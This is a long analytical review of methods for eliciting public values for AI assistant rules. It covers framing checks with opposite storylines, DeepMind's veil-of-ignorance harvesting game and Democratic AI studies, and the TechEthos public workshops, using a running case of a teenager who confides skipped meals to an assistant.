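When a vivid format changes the results, people may have understood the question better or merely reacted to the presentation. The size of the change can help distinguish the two. Better understanding should reduce random slips, which in the earlier example made 60% support for alerts look like 57%. Removing every slip would therefore raise support by only 3 points. If both sides had been slipping equally often, fewer slips could not explain a rise to 75% or a fall to 45%.

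The medical studies use the same idea. Random error shrinks all of a group's weights by the same proportion, so the ratio between any two stays the same. The ratios hardly changed in the study by Vass and colleagues, as one would expect if the story only reduced errors. But they changed in the study by Bywall and colleagues, so something about the tool altered what patients cared about or believed.

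Researchers can find out which by checking what people believe. The mother who comes to favor alerts once the game corrects her mistake about transcripts has a good reason for her new view. If parents who already knew the facts change their minds just as much, the cause must be something else, perhaps a consideration they had overlooked or the music. Asking them for their reasons would help distinguish the two. Gros and colleagues show how useful a factual question can be. If they had not asked about danger, the animations would have looked like a clear improvement.

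Reactions to music and camera angles probably fade sooner than reasons do, but asking people again later is a weak test if they remember their earlier answers. Discussion with others might also weaken framing effects, which experiments on deliberation could test.

### Two opposite storylines

Researchers can also test whether a conclusion depends on the plot by giving two groups versions of a story that favor opposite conclusions, and keeping only the conclusions that both groups reach. In one version of the girl's story, the assistant keeps her secret, she collapses, and her parents discover that it knew. In the other, it alerts her parents, they react angrily, she stops confiding in anyone, and she collapses. The two versions should be equally long and equally dramatic. Both groups should also get the same figures on how often these outcomes occur, if clinicians have them.

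The researchers would decide in advance how large a difference between the groups to tolerate, say 10 percentage points. They would then assign people to the stories at random and question them afterwards, outside the story. Suppose 84% of the first group and 82% of the second want the assistant to warn the girl, before she tells it more, that it cannot promise secrecy. That rule could go into a draft. If 66% of the first group but only 41% of the second want an alert after two weeks of skipped meals, the result mostly reflects which story people saw.

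Testing whether answers stay the same across two versions of a game takes more people than most workshops have. With 400 people in each group and opinion split about 60 to 40, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 7 points. With 20 in each group, it is about 30 points, so the two versions could seem to agree by chance. An online game could recruit enough people, and a workshop could then explore the reasons behind the answers that stayed the same.

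A third group should read the same facts without any story. Both versions end with the girl in danger, so both might make people overestimate how often skipped meals lead to a collapse, just as the animated traffic scenes made harmless situations look dangerous. The two story groups would then agree because they shared this bias, which would show up as a gap between their answers and the third group's.

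If the answers fail the check, the researchers can show each group the other story and ask again. If the groups now agree, each story probably supplied a consideration that the other lacked, and the developer should use the later answers. If the groups still differ depending on which story they saw first, the public has no settled view on that threshold, and the developer should leave it to clinicians and say so openly.

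The check works poorly when one story is far more realistic than the other. If research showed that alerts almost never drive teenagers into silence, requiring a rule to survive both versions would give a rare outcome as much influence as a common one. The figures that accompany the stories should reduce this problem, but vivid events can still influence players more than numbers do. It would also help if people who favor alerts wrote one story, people who oppose them wrote the other, and each side corrected the other's factual mistakes before anyone plays.

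## Games in which players choose an AI assistant's principle

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) came close to testing whether a game can produce stable values for AI. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, players chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow, saw what the assistant did, and then chose again after being moved to a new position. The assistant harvests trees, so its principle is very different from a rule for handling a teenager's secret, but a developer could use the same method.

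### Choosing without knowing your position

The "veil of ignorance" comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it, so that they couldn't tailor the rules to their own advantage. Rawls predicted that they would put the worst-off first. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would aim for the largest total well-being, because that gives the best average outcome to someone equally likely to end up in any position.

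Part of this disagreement is about risk. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2025) describes a version by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which people consider their prospects in every position and their attitudes to risk. As a result, they weight each person's interests according to how well off that person is.

Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher who also worked on the harvesting experiment, had proposed this way of choosing principles for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He thought people behind the veil would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant, for a company's consumer service and for AI in schools, health care or welfare.

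### The harvesting game

Weidinger and colleagues recruited people in Britain through an online panel. They told each participant that they and three other people would harvest trees in separate fields with help from an AI assistant, and that every tree in their own field would add to their bonus. The other three were actually bots. The researchers assigned the fields at random, and these ranged from very sparse to very dense. Each participant also learned that they alone would choose the assistant's principle, and that the others would never find out who had chosen it.

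Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. Under the worst-off principle, it collected trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged", meaning those with sparse fields. Under the maximizing principle, it would "collect as many trees as possible", so it worked in the dense fields, where it could gather more. Half of the participants knew their field before they chose, while the other half chose behind the veil and learned their field afterwards.

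Someone behind the veil who wanted only money and didn't mind risk should have chosen to maximize, because that produced more trees in total and every field was equally likely. Choosing the principle that favored the worst-off therefore meant accepting a lower bonus on average, for either safety or fairness. Participants could earn only small sums, 25 pence for each of two comprehension questions and up to £1.50 from the harvest. The researchers eventually paid everyone the full £1.50 so that nobody lost money by being generous.

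In four of the five studies, participants read about the task, chose a principle and then saw a bar chart of the harvest. This took 11 or 12 minutes. The third study replaced the description with a real-time game. Players practiced the controls, watched 50-second videos of the assistant following each principle, and chose one. They then spent a minute steering a figure around their field while the assistant moved between fields. This version took about 21 minutes.

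### What players chose

Of the 2,508 participants, 2,101 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed the comprehension test. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of a choice behind the veil divided by the odds of the same choice in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 40% of the control group chose the worst-off principle, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63% chose it behind the veil.

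| Study | Version | People analyzed | Choosing the worst-off principle | Keeping a choice despite a selfish reason to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text and charts | 209 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Same as study 1, with more people | 776 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 707 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Players knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

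The larger studies are the better guide to the size of the effect. Study 1 estimated the first ratio at 9.3, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6, so the true effect could easily have been much smaller. The researchers preregistered studies 2 and 3, and both found a clear but more modest effect.

The real-time game did not clearly outperform the text. Its effects were slightly smaller than those in study 2, though the difference could be chance. Players chose the principle before the minute of harvesting, so the tutorial and the videos were the only parts of the game that could have influenced their choice. Because the control group played the same game, study 3 shows the veil's effect within a game but provides little evidence about what playing adds.

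In study 5, participants saw the same bar charts as in study 1 but no description of the principles, and the researchers did not detect an effect of the veil on choice. DeepMind's own summary, *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), nevertheless reports that the pattern held in all five versions, as does *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"* (Dolan, 2023).

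Much of the effect could come from the wording of the descriptions. "Most disadvantaged" invites sympathy, and "as many trees as possible" leaves out that the extra trees go to people who already have plenty. But study 5 was small and, judging by the uncertainty in the other studies, had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in study 2. Even without the descriptions, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group did. A developer would need a larger study that tried several wordings.

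Weidinger and colleagues think fairness drives the choice more than fear of ending up with a bad field. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and their political orientation for even less. One participant wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

However, this comparison favors fairness, because the researchers measured attitudes to risk with general questions but took mentions of fairness from people's explanations of the choice they had just made. Someone who has chosen to help the worst-off will naturally call that choice fair, whatever their original motive. Fairness also does not easily explain Study 4, in which the veil still made people more likely to choose the worst-off principle when they knew that the only other beneficiaries were bots. Some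 of them may have been protecting themselves in case they got a sparse field.

### Choosing again from another field

After the harvest, the researchers asked participants why they had chosen their principle. They then tested reflective endorsement by giving each person a new field at random and asking which principle they would want in another round.

The informative cases are people whose principle helped them in the first round but would not help them in the next. In study 2, among people who had chosen the worst-off principle and then moved to a dense field, 66% of those who chose behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximize and then moved to a sparse field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept their choice.

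The veil did not make choices more stable in general. People who chose to maximize behind it abandoned that principle about as readily as anyone else. If the veil had led everyone to a considered judgment, these people should have kept their principle too. More likely, many of them wanted a larger bonus, and the other principle offered one once they had a sparse field.

Self-interest also explains much of the switching in the control group. In study 2, 96 people behind the veil and 166 in the control group had a selfish reason to switch. If the groups were equal in size and half of each moved to the other kind of field, about 86% of the control group must have first chosen the principle that benefited them. When these people switched, they may still have been choosing whichever principle benefited them, so the switch doesn't necessarily mean their values changed.

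Because of this, the gap between 66% and 30% is larger than the veil's effect. Suppose nearly everyone in the control group with a sparse field chose the worst-off principle. Since 30% of them kept it after moving to a dense field, about 30% of people would stand by it without a veil even when it put them at a disadvantage. Now suppose 60% of the veil group chose it. Since 66% of those kept it, they would make up about 40% of the whole group (0.60 × 0.66). The veil would then have raised the share who stand by the principle by 10 percentage points, not 36. If 75% of the veil group had chosen it, the rise would be about 20 points. That is still a worthwhile effect, but much of the gap comes from self-interested people in the control group who chose the worst-off principle only while it benefited them.

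The order of the questions may also have encouraged some participants to keep their choice. Those who had just written that they wanted to be fair to everyone would have looked inconsistent if they switched, while those who had written that they wanted more trees would not. Weidinger and colleagues found that participants who mentioned fairness behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, which fits both a sincere commitment and a wish to seem consistent. Asking half of the participants for their reasons only after the second choice would help separate these explanations.

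The second round came within minutes of the first and was also hypothetical, so players lost nothing by keeping a principle. In the real-time version, the researchers excluded 421 of the 707 players from this analysis because their harvests did not match their positions. For example, a slow player in a dense field might have gathered the fewest trees and reasonably felt like the one who needed help. The exclusion is sensible, but it leaves 286 players, selected partly by their skill at the game.

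### Real money and longer menus

Tests with real money are less encouraging. Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020), in *Does impartial reasoning matter in economic decisions?*, paired students in Granada to earn money by encoding words. One member of each pair had ten minutes and the other had six. Each then proposed how to divide their joint earnings, and the researchers carried out one of the two proposals at random. Half of the 160 students had first spent two minutes behind a veil of ignorance, privately stating how the money should be divided before they knew how long they would have to work.

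Marcon and colleagues expected the veil exercise to make students share more equally, but it did not. Those with ten minutes claimed 86% of the money on average after the exercise, compared with 78% without it. Those with six minutes claimed about 74% either way. A hypothetical second choice, like the one in the harvesting game, might therefore overstate how firmly people hold to a principle when it requires them to give something up.

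People seem more likely to choose a fair rule and keep to it when they agree on it with others than when they think alone. *Distributive Justice in the Lab*, by Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo, compared the two and found that few people did both without an actual agreement. *Conformity Preferences and the Rawlsian Sense of Justice* reviews related experiments in which people more often kept an agreement made behind a veil if they expected others to keep it, or if they were still dealing with the people they had made it with. Players in the harvesting game chose alone. A developer could instead have small groups agree on a principle before the game reveals anyone's role, and then see who keeps to it.

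People behind the veil don't always favor the worst-off, either. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes the summary of a study in which 138 people voted on how to distribute rewards, first behind a veil and then over five rounds as their status changed by chance. Behind the veil, they preferred inequality that favored those at the top. Once they knew their status, those at the bottom wanted more equality, and preferences kept shifting with status. The blog concludes that the preference for inequality behind the veil deserves "high ethical weight". Anyone who treats the veil as proof of fairness in the harvesting game would also have to take that argument seriously.

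Experiments on self-driving cars have given people another reason to maximize the number of lives saved. *Moral Decision Making* discusses work by Huang and colleagues in which participants had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the car swerved and a 9 in 10 chance if it did not. Swerving was therefore both the selfish choice and the one that saved the most lives, and participants were told to answer purely out of self-interest. In the harvesting game, by contrast, a cautious player could protect herself by choosing the worst-off principle. The results of a veil experiment depend heavily on how the designer sets up the risks.

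Players' choices also depend on which principles they are offered. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups to agree on one of four principles for distributing income. The most popular was to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Decisions Behind the Veil* (2018) reports wide support for maximizing total welfare and for fair equality of opportunity, with total welfare taking priority. Players in the harvesting game could choose neither a guaranteed minimum nor equal help for everyone, so some who chose the worst-off principle may have settled for the closest option. Similarly, people choosing whom a self-driving car should spare could not ask it to ignore sex. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing both missing options in the harvesting game.

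No team seems to have repeated the harvesting game with new human players since 2023. The nearest recent work, *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of language models that discussed the principles and reached a decision. The models also favored maximizing income with a guaranteed minimum, but agreed on it far more often than the human groups had. Their choices varied with the underlying model and with the language used to describe the people they were told to portray. A developer could use simulated players to find faults in a game cheaply, but these results are a good reason not to count the players' choices as public input.

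### Training a rule on players' votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), another DeepMind team let players vote on rules they had experienced. Four players received coins each round and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how to divide it among them. In most games one player received more coins than the other three, and these amounts never changed.

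Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others have 2 coins each and put in both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

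Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes. They trained it with simulated players that imitated how people had behaved in earlier games, because training with live players would have been slow and expensive. The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the standard rules, and voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against strict egalitarianism, 61% against libertarianism and 55% against liberal egalitarianism. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 62% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they received.

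These votes had consequences, since a group's chance of replaying under a rule equaled that rule's share of its votes. But there was no veil of ignorance, so players knew whether they were rich or poor and that this would not change. The best predictor of a vote was how much a rule had paid the player relative to their starting coins, and the researchers built the simulated voters on that basis. The system therefore learned what would satisfy players in their current positions, and nobody tested whether players would endorse the same rule from another position.

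Majority voting also gave three poorer players more influence than one rich player. The researchers acknowledge that this method could favor a majority at a minority's expense, and they deny that their results support government by AI. In their game, though, neglecting the minority backfired. A different rule, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own return, favored the poorer players so heavily that the rich player stopped contributing, and 57% of people preferred the original AI rule. The girl who skips meals could put similar pressure on a majority of parents only by refusing to talk to the assistant.

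A popular rule still has to be put into words that people can understand. Koster and colleagues gave the system no memory so that they could describe its rule in terms of what players contributed. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later game about sustaining a shared resource, with an AI system trained to maximize the group's total earnings instead of its votes. The system gave generously when the shared pool was full and briefly gave less to people who returned little. The researchers wrote a simpler rule that imitated this behavior. It performed about as well as the AI system, and players preferred it.

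A developer could do something similar with conversations. Players could experience several ways of handling the girl's secret and vote on them, and the developer could then write the rule that best explains the votes. The developer should also ask players whether they accept the written rule, because people who liked the outcomes might still object to it.

### From trees to a teenager's secret

A conversational assistant usually talks to one person at a time, but its specification distributes benefits and risks among users because the same default applies to everyone. If the assistant urges every teenager who mentions a diet to talk to an adult, it may help a few who are in danger and irritate many who are not. In a veil game, players could choose that default before they know which of these teenagers they will be.

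Putting the worst-off first would not settle the girl's case, however. In the harvesting game, the number of trees showed who was worst off. Among teenagers, it could be a girl whose illness nobody notices or a girl whose father becomes violent when he gets an alert, and much of the dispute is about which girl is worse off. Gabriel and McKee acknowledge that the effects of their two principles were unusually clear, and that AI in other settings may need many rules with complicated side effects.

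"Help the most disadvantaged" is also too general for judging a reply. A reviewer could not use it to decide whether the assistant should promise the girl secrecy, mention a doctor or ask about the father. *C3AI* (2025) lists principles for conversational models such as "Choose the response that least controls the user." A reviewer could at least use this one to compare two replies to the girl, although people would still disagree about close cases.

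People may judge a principle differently when they see it among others. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants rated the principles of two AI constitutions one at a time, and their preferences did not differ significantly between the two sets, either for their own use or for governing AI. Factuality had mattered when people compared whole constitutions but ranked only tenth of the 20 principles when they rated each alone. A game that offers two isolated principles could miss such differences, so the developer should also show players how the chosen principle fits with the rest of the specification.

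Rawls's argument may not cover a company's product. He meant his principles for the basic institutions of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether private corporations belong among them. A developer can still use the veil of ignorance to reduce self-interest, but it can't claim Rawls's authority for the resulting rule. Two of the harvesting game's creators said in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023) that experiments like theirs cannot determine principles for AI without democratically legitimate procedures. They added that developers would have to consult people repeatedly, because views on AI are likely to change.

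The game could provide evidence of which burdens people accept. Players might choose a rule before learning whether they will be the girl whose illness goes unnoticed, the girl with a violent father, a teenager on a harmless diet or a worried parent. The options should include a guaranteed minimum, such as acting on any danger to life and otherwise leaving the decision to the teenager. This option is close to the most popular choice in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, and it would fit a specification that combines a few rules nobody can override with defaults that users can change.

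The researchers would then assign roles and ask again three weeks later, with real stakes if they could find a suitable incentive. They should also ask parents what they want as parents, because a mother who ignores her assigned role will still answer with her daughter in mind. If most players assigned the role of parent still accepted a rule that withholds some information from them, the developer could cite this as a reason for the default. The developer would still need to ask clinicians what counts as a danger to life, and teenagers whether they would keep talking to an assistant that followed the rule.

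## Reports from public games and speculative design workshops

Players in the harvesting game could choose between only two principles, both written by researchers. Other games, and workshops built on imagined futures, give people more room to raise their own concerns. TechEthos, a European project, used both games and workshops, and two smaller teams built games about digital privacy and rescue drones. None of these projects had a control group or reported asking the same people the same questions twice, so they can't show that playing makes answers steadier. They may still uncover options and objections that a survey's author would have left out.

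### The Citizen World Council

TechEthos, an EU-funded project that ran from 2021 to 2023, was preparing ethics guidelines for climate engineering, brain technologies and "digital extended reality", which covered virtual worlds and language technology such as chatbots. Its researchers built a board game to find out what the public valued. Umbrello, Vermaas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Tools to develop and advance scenarios* how they designed the game with specialists in games, ethics and science communication.

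Three to seven players sit at a table as members of a Citizen World Council. They decide which technologies the world should develop in the first round, where people should use them in the second, and which ethical problems matter most in the third. Choices cost tokens, and discarding a card also removes later cards that depend on it. Each choice can also shift a scale for a social factor such as inequality, and the players work together to keep these scales from reaching a breaking point. *Ethical playgrounds* (Mehnert, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), the project's journal article on the game and its results, describes the task as balancing technological progress against the well-being of society.

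The designers gave players no characters because they wanted to hear people's own opinions. But a player who sits on a world council may answer on the world's behalf, just as some Swiss respondents who played a mayoral candidate began mediating between the townspeople. The rules also reward balance, so a player who favors a compromise by the end may have learned to do so from the game.

TechEthos planned 18 workshops in Austria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Serbia, Spain and Sweden. *Evolution of advanced TechEthos scenarios* (Buchinger, Mehnert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers held 20 between December 2022 and March 2023, with about 330 players. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports more than 700 citizens, but this appears to include the audiences of 15 introductory talks. Only 37 people played with the cards on language technology.

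Each workshop lasted about four hours, including 45 minutes for the game. After the game, players discussed the world they had created and filled in a questionnaire. A moderator at each table noted which cards people discussed and the reasons they gave, and the organizers translated these notes into English. Four researchers then labeled more than 1,700 comments and grouped the labels into 25 values, such as human health, autonomy and accountability.

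In the final questionnaire, over 70% of players were excited or very excited about the technologies, and about half were concerned or a little concerned. In *Citizen awareness and attitudes towards emerging technologies*, Sahota (2023) summarizes this as acceptance on condition that certain problems are prevented. The figures don't show whether the game changed anyone's mind. Players also gave their opinions before the game, but Buchinger, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) warn in *Anticipation of societal embedding of new and emerging technologies* that the two sets of questions differed too much to compare directly.

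Players gave the earlier answers after a short presentation. They put green dots on technologies that excited them and red dots on those that worried them, and they could use both colors on the same technology. The 37 people in the language groups placed 94 green and 58 red dots on three technologies: chatbots, programs that write and analyze text, and programs that read emotions. That makes 152 dots for 111 judgments (37 people × 3 technologies), so if nobody put two dots of one color on the same technology, at least 41 judgments (37%) included both colors.

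A survey that asked whether people were for or against each technology would have hidden this ambivalence. The presentation may have contributed to it, but the game's emphasis on balance didn't cause it, because nobody had started playing.

### Working out values from a player's moves

Other researchers use games to infer what an individual values. At the University of Southampton, Deshmukh and colleagues built a game in which the player flies a rescue drone over a city and puts out fires. She may have to choose between a burning building with many people inside and one with a few. She may also have to decide whether to risk the drone near a store of fireworks, or whether to enter a restricted area such as an airport.

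At the end, the player sees how closely her choices fit three ethical theories. Saving the larger group counts toward utilitarianism, the ethics of maximizing total benefit. The fireworks test bravery, which represents virtue ethics, and the airport tests deontology, the ethics of duties and rules.

But a single move can have several explanations. A player who avoids the fireworks may be timid, or she may have a utilitarian reason, such as saving the drone for the next fire. A player who stays out of the airport may respect the rule or may fear hitting an airplane. The researchers could settle this by asking players for their reasons, but then they would be relying on the kind of self-report that the game was supposed to improve on.

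The 2025 paper was a demonstration and reported no results from players. Deshmukh and colleagues planned to validate the game with real users and compare it with questionnaires. They also suggested that real drones could learn from players' actions. This would be risky before anyone has checked the inferences, because a drone trained to avoid fireworks would avoid them regardless of the players' reasons for doing so.

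De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) tested their inferences in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, though with only ten people. The participants, aged 21 to 66, played a role-playing game about digital privacy. Five had played in an earlier study, and the researchers recruited the other five through personal contacts. A researcher led two groups through a story about an online scam, in sessions of about 90 minutes and two hours. Players acted as themselves, and nobody could win or lose. In one scene, a concierge asks for help with a new account and a secure password. Players do not know that he has a useful lead, which he may withhold if they rush him.

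Besides the players' choices, the researchers collected players' descriptions of themselves from before the game and diaries they kept during it. Players could also ask ChatGPT for advice, as many of them did in daily life. The researcher took notes, and each group compared the story with real experiences afterwards. A language model sorted this material into tables, which the researchers checked. They then gave the tables to ChatGPT, along with a description of the game and some background on anthropology, and asked it to write a moral profile of each player.

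A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions. One asked whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a 50% discount. Using the profiles, the model predicted 81% of the answers correctly. A version without the anthropology material got 68% right, and one with only the tables got 51%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. A program that always predicts the more common answer is a fairer comparison than a coin flip, which would get half the answers right. If 80% of the answers were cautious, such a program would score 80% without using any information about the players. All three versions of the model also used data from the game, so the test cannot show whether an ordinary questionnaire would have worked as well. The 13-point gap between the best two versions amounts to 13 answers from ten people, which could easily be chance.

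People's inconsistency also limits how well any profile can predict their hard choices. In the kidney studies, people wavered so often on divisive pairs that even a model based on everyone's settled view would have been right only 86 to 90% of the time. A score of 81% from a single evening's play would be remarkable if all ten questions were that hard, so some were probably easy.

De Ninno and colleagues told the model that its data "do not reveal stable personality traits or fixed moral values". Yet the predictions could succeed only if something about the players stayed the same for a few days, and that may have been a value, a habit or a lesson from the game. One player, who regularly used public Wi-Fi without concern, learned about the risks while playing. If this player later gave a cautious answer, the model could have predicted it correctly without identifying anything the player valued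 before the game.

Even a reliable profile would be of limited use in a behavior specification. It could help an assistant guess what one user wants, but the developer has to choose defaults for everyone.

### Stories from possible futures

Before it involved the public, the TechEthos team wrote nine short stories about possible futures and discussed them with 34 experts in three online workshops. Someone read each story aloud, and participants silently wrote down their reactions before discussing the ethical issues in small groups. The organizers told participants not to seek consensus and kept the writers' names secret, even when a writer was present, so that people could criticize the stories freely.

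One story, "Speakers for the dead", resembles the design fictions described earlier. In it, software writes messages that seem to come from dead people's accounts and sends them to their friends and relatives. The experts pointed out that neither the dead nor their heirs had any way to stop this. They also asked who should count as the author of a text that a machine produces from many people's writing.

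Some of the most useful comments rejected a story's assumptions. The eight experts on virtual worlds questioned whether the technology solved any real problem in schools or mainly gave companies a way to profit from education. The experts on brain technologies noticed that all three of their stories assumed healthy people would use the devices to improve themselves. They warned that debating this possibility drew attention away from how companies develop such devices, including by testing them on animals. A questionnaire could easily have measured how much people worried about each imagined product without revealing that they doubted the premise.

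After the game, players in the public workshops also invented a day in the life of someone in the world they had just created. The script included a rule from improvised theater, "Yes, and…", which means accepting the last speaker's idea and adding to it. This keeps a story moving, but it discourages objections. In a story about the girl who skips meals, a father who thinks no teenager should confide in a machine would have to accept that she does and then describe her afternoon. A facilitator could fix this by adding a second round in which people may answer "No, because".

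Participants also brought their own references, mentioning *The Matrix*, *Minority Report* and cyborgs when they discussed virtual reality and brain implants. A facilitator can ask someone who mentions *The Matrix* what she expects a real product to do. She may name a specific worry that a specification could address, such as not knowing whether she is talking to a person.

### What a fixed-choice survey would have missed

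A survey can measure support for the options it lists, but workshop participants sometimes introduce a different comparison. Vetenskap & Allmänhet, the Swedish organization that ran three of the TechEthos workshops, quotes a participant who had brain surgery for epilepsy and would rather have kept the piece of brain that surgeons removed. This person was comparing a brain device with an operation, whereas a healthy respondent who says that implants are frightening is probably comparing them with no treatment.

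The girl's mother might compare the assistant with a school counselor, while the girl might compare it with having nobody to talk to. They could then disagree about whether it should keep the girl's secret even if they cared equally about her safety. A developer could therefore ask separately about teenagers who have an adult they trust and those who don't.

People's reasons for their answers can also change what a developer should do. In the virtual-reality groups, 58% of the dots on the metaverse were red, and players' main reason was that they distrusted Meta, the company they associated with it. Similarly, a parent might oppose alerts because she doesn't want OpenAI to keep records about her family. Limiting what the company stores might satisfy her, but rewording the assistant's reply would not.

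Many comments contained conditions. One player thought that climate engineering might be a good solution if every country could benefit, then added that poor countries have no vote, "so the rich will decide everybody's destiny". Another thought that simulating voices could be very useful with good regulation, citing the actor Val Kilmer, who had throat cancer. A yes-or-no question would discard these conditions, which are often the part of the answer a specification needs. For example, "tell her parents" is a poor rule for a girl who is afraid of her father, and a participant improves it by adding "unless she's afraid of them".

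Workshops can also show where people agree on the facts but disagree about how to judge them. Some players in the language groups feared that writers, translators and journalists would lose their jobs, while others welcomed relief from "mundane repetitive jobs". Players on both sides would have agreed with a survey statement that chatbots will replace some human work.

A person's behavior can also conflict with her own opinion. One player in the privacy game knew that sharing an email address was risky, but did it when the others insisted and criticized the decision afterwards. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only her disapproval. Her considered view is a better basis for a rule than her slip, but the slip also matters, because a rule that relies on each user to refuse will not protect people who give in under pressure.

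Refusals are easy to misread. One player in the privacy game refused to report a scam to the police because an institution had let them down before. On a questionnaire, this could have looked like indifference to crime. Another player left the story early because it resembled a scam they had lived through, but stayed for the discussion. Most online studies would have counted that player as a drop-out and discarded their answers, yet people with such experiences may know the most about the subject. A teenager with an eating disorder who can't bear to play through the girl's story could be excluded in the same way.

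The TechEthos game gave players little room to reject the technologies. They had a limited number of votes and a fixed set of cards, and moderators asked which technologies they would like to see developed further. Objections therefore appear mainly in the players' comments. One player in a group on brain technology said, "If we lose our autonomy, there is no point in discussing anything else". The game needed a way for a table to reject all of the technologies.

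Researchers might collect some of these comments more cheaply by adding open questions to a survey, but people tend to write short answers, and nobody is there to ask what they mean. A good comparison would run a workshop with one group, give another group an online form with the same background material, and count the distinct and usable conditions each group produced.

### Who spoke and who interpreted

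The TechEthos players were unusually interested in technology. In its announcement, the project invited "all technology enthusiasts out there". About 47% of players said they came mainly out of curiosity about technology and another 12% because they were passionate about it. About 46% had a university degree. Many had probably attended one of the introductory talks, which the organizers used to recruit players.

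Through local associations, the organizers also recruited migrants, isolated older people, people with disabilities and others who rarely take part in such events. In Austria and Sweden, more than half of the players belonged to these groups. This broadened the discussions, but at the Swedish workshop on brain technology, some players found the language and the idea of the game hard to follow and could not finish all three rounds even with extra time. If only confident readers can finish the game, it will miss the views of some of the people the organizers worked hardest to recruit.

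The workshops also began shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so many players were reacting to news reports or to a few weeks of use. Their hopes and fears may have been sincere, but a developer revising a specification in late 2026 would need to ask people who have lived with these systems for years.

Facilitators and game cards could have influenced the results. In Sweden, researchers introduced the technologies before play. The privacy researcher led the game, played all the other characters and observed the players at the same time, which De Ninno and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. In TechEthos, the cards for the third round came from the project's own ethical analysis and stories. Buchinger and colleagues acknowledge that cards can frame the discussion and say they tried to keep the wording balanced. Still, a player's concern about accountability is weaker evidence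 when it follows a card on the subject than when the player raises it unprompted.

Some of the 1,700 comments quote a player, but others are a moderator's summary of what the whole table discussed, such as "The centre of discussion was the lack of access". One entry might therefore represent five people, and a talkative player might account for ten entries. The researchers also counted labels rather than people, so a single comment about pollution and biodiversity added two to the total for healthy ecosystems. A developer can learn from these totals which subjects came up often, but not how many players cared about each.

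For language technology, the most common value was responsible use and accountability, with about one label in nine. Human connection, usefulness, efficiency and safety each had about one in fourteen. With so few players, one lively table could have changed this order. A later passage in the report is also inconsistent with it, listing efficiency as the most frequent value for language technology.

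The project's summaries show how much the reported values depend on interpretation. In May 2023, the team named three values that mattered across all the technologies: safety and reliability; equity, diversity and inclusion; and responsible use and accountability. In November, it summarized the same workshops again and named equity, reliability, and "healthy people and planet". The team had made accountability part of reliability and added health and the environment as a separate value. Both summaries are reasonable, but a developer that read only the second might not realize that accountability had come first in the discussions of chatbots.

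Buchinger and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have produced a different list of 25 values and that translation may have lost some meaning. The four researchers discussed their labels until they agreed. This made the list consistent, but testing it would require a second team to label the same comments independently. Showing participants the final list and asking whether they recognize their own views in it would also help.

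### "It was never meant to be a measurement"

Many speculative designers would reply that these criticisms miss the point, because their work is meant to provoke debate rather than measure opinion. Parts of TechEthos fit this description, since the team wrote some cards to stir up disagreement and used the public's comments to enrich its stories about the future. Buchinger and colleagues also explain that further checks on the 25 values were beyond the project's scope, because the EU had funded it to coordinate and support others' work, not as a research study. In the later report, they argue that asking whether society "accepts" a technology is unhelpful, since the answer depends on who is asked and about which features.

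The reply is a good one as far as it goes. A workshop can be too small to measure opinion and still be large enough to find out what people might object to. Suppose that one person in 20 would raise a particular concern about the girl, such as a violent father. In a random group of 37 people, the chance that at least one of them raises it is:

1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 0.85

Ten people would have only a 40% chance of raising it, but that may still be better than a team of employees with similar backgrounds would do. Measuring support takes far more people. If half of the 37 favored an alert, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, even if the organizers had chosen them at random. Self-selection distorts percentages more than it limits discovery, although a concern can't come up if everyone who has it stays home.

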